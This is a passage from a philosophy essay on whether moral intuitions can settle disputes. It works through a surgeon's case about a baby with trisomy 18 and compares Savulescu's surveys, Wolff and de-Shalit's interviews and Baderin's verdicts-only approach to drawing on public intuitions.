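The surgeon can also treat her intuition as open to challenge. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) agree with Huemer that evidence of bias can defeat an intuition, and add that an unbiased intuition gains support if people in many cultures share it. So her colleagues can ask whether she would feel the same about a baby without trisomy 18, or whether she is tired of losing patients after long operations. An intuition ends discussion only if the person who has it refuses to answer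 such questions, and someone who cites a principle can also refuse.

Good reasons do not always keep a discussion going, either. Williams offers, as an example of an ethical truth that might be certain, that one shouldn't operate on a child without an anaesthetic if there is a choice. He doubts that the example would trouble an amoralist, who gives ethical considerations no weight. He also imagines people who have come to take a philosopher away, and asks, "What will the professor's justification do, when they break down the door".

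These replies show that people who rely on intuitions can continue a discussion for much longer than critics suggest, but not that they will reach agreement. Two surgeons might answer every question honestly, in a discussion that meets all of Habermas's conditions, and still disagree about the girl. But Brock, who rejects foundationalism, accepts that some moral disagreements cannot be resolved even in principle, so the surgeons would be no better off replacing intuitionism with his view. Either way, the hospital needs some procedure for deciding, such as asking for a second opinion or going to court.

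### Using the public's intuitions

If public decisions depend partly on intuitions, it matters whose intuitions they are. Philosophers have proposed several ways to involve more than one person in reflective equilibrium:

| Proposal | Whose verdicts on cases? | Whose principles? | Who fits them together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Each person's own | Each person's own | Each person separately |
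| Surveys | The public's | Leading ethical theories and widely shared principles | Policymakers and experts, sometimes with citizens |
| Interviews | Philosophers' and the public's | Philosophers' and the public's | Philosophers, perhaps with the public |
| Verdicts only | The public's | Philosophers' | Philosophers |

As Knight explains, John Rawls, in his later work, and Norman Daniels hoped that people with different religions and moral outlooks might each reach their own reflective equilibrium and find that they all support the same political principles, for different reasons. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian could both accept that hospitals must not deceive parents, even if they disagree about why deception is wrong.

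Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?*, asks when people should compare their results. Nobody ever completely reaches equilibrium, so there is no obvious time to do it. If the Catholic and the utilitarian disagree, they will want to know which judgement or principle divides them, and each may then revise her own views. They are then no longer working separately, and the proposal has become a different method.

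Savulescu and colleagues prefer surveys. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, which collected over 40 million responses from people around the world about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also preferred to save people of high social status. To decide which of these preferences should affect policy, Savulescu and colleagues propose two steps:

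1. Screen the answers. Researchers check that they represent the whole population and don't depend on order or wording, and compare what people say with what they do where possible.
2. Test the remaining preferences against ethical theories and principles. A preference gains support if several different theories agree with it, and policymakers should ignore it if most reasonable theories reject it.

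Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, applies collective reflective equilibrium to the case of a rescuer who can reach either a lifeboat with five people or another with one. In a survey of 109 people, 107 said they would save the five and two said they would toss a coin. Utilitarians would also save the five, and so would someone who didn't know which of the six people she was, because that policy would give her a five-in-six chance of living instead of one in two. An egalitarian who wants everyone to have an equal chance would toss the coin. Savulescu concludes that saving the greater number is a highly plausible policy.

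The method is less helpful when the theories are more evenly divided. Savulescu asks whether a baby with trisomy 18 should have the same chance of a donor heart as any other child. On the egalitarian view she should, but if the goal is the greatest total health benefit, she would probably have lower priority because she is likely to live for less time. Public opinion might favour the second view, since earlier research by one of the three philosophers found that people always put those without disabilities first, even when the disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no "ready recipe" for cases where some theories support a popular intuition and others conflict with it. They suggest giving more weight to theories that match the public's views, but then the same public preference would count twice, once as an intuition and once as support for a theory.

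For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and professionals who worked with them. They treated the interviewees' theories, as well as their intuitions, as contributions to philosophy. The interviews led them to add the ability to communicate in the local language to their list of important capabilities. This is a useful discovery that a philosopher who has always spoken the local language could easily miss.

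Baderin objects that most people don't have the sort of theories that Wolff and de-Shalit hoped to learn from. People's principles may also conflict with their verdicts about particular cases. In one study, people rejected the principle that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but when they read about particular people who performed better because of their talents, they tended to say that the more talented deserved more. An interviewer who wanted to use the public's theory of desert would have to decide which answer to believe.

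Baderin's solution is to ask the public only for verdicts on cases. A philosopher who has defended a principle for years may judge a new case by that principle without noticing, so her verdict gives the principle no independent support. People who have never heard of the principle don't have this problem. Baderin compares them to the independent coders who classify observations in an experiment without knowing what the researchers hope to find. The philosopher then fits the verdicts together with principles, and she may reject some of the verdicts.

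Members of the public will often disagree about a case, however. Baderin would begin with the majority's verdict and give it less weight the more disagreement there is. This works well for random mistakes but badly for a popular prejudice, which would get more weight the more people shared it. She suggests looking for suspicious patterns, such as verdicts that vary with social class and so may reflect self-interest. But if nearly everyone undervalued the lives of disabled children, researchers would find no such pattern, and the philosopher would need some other reason to distrust the majority.
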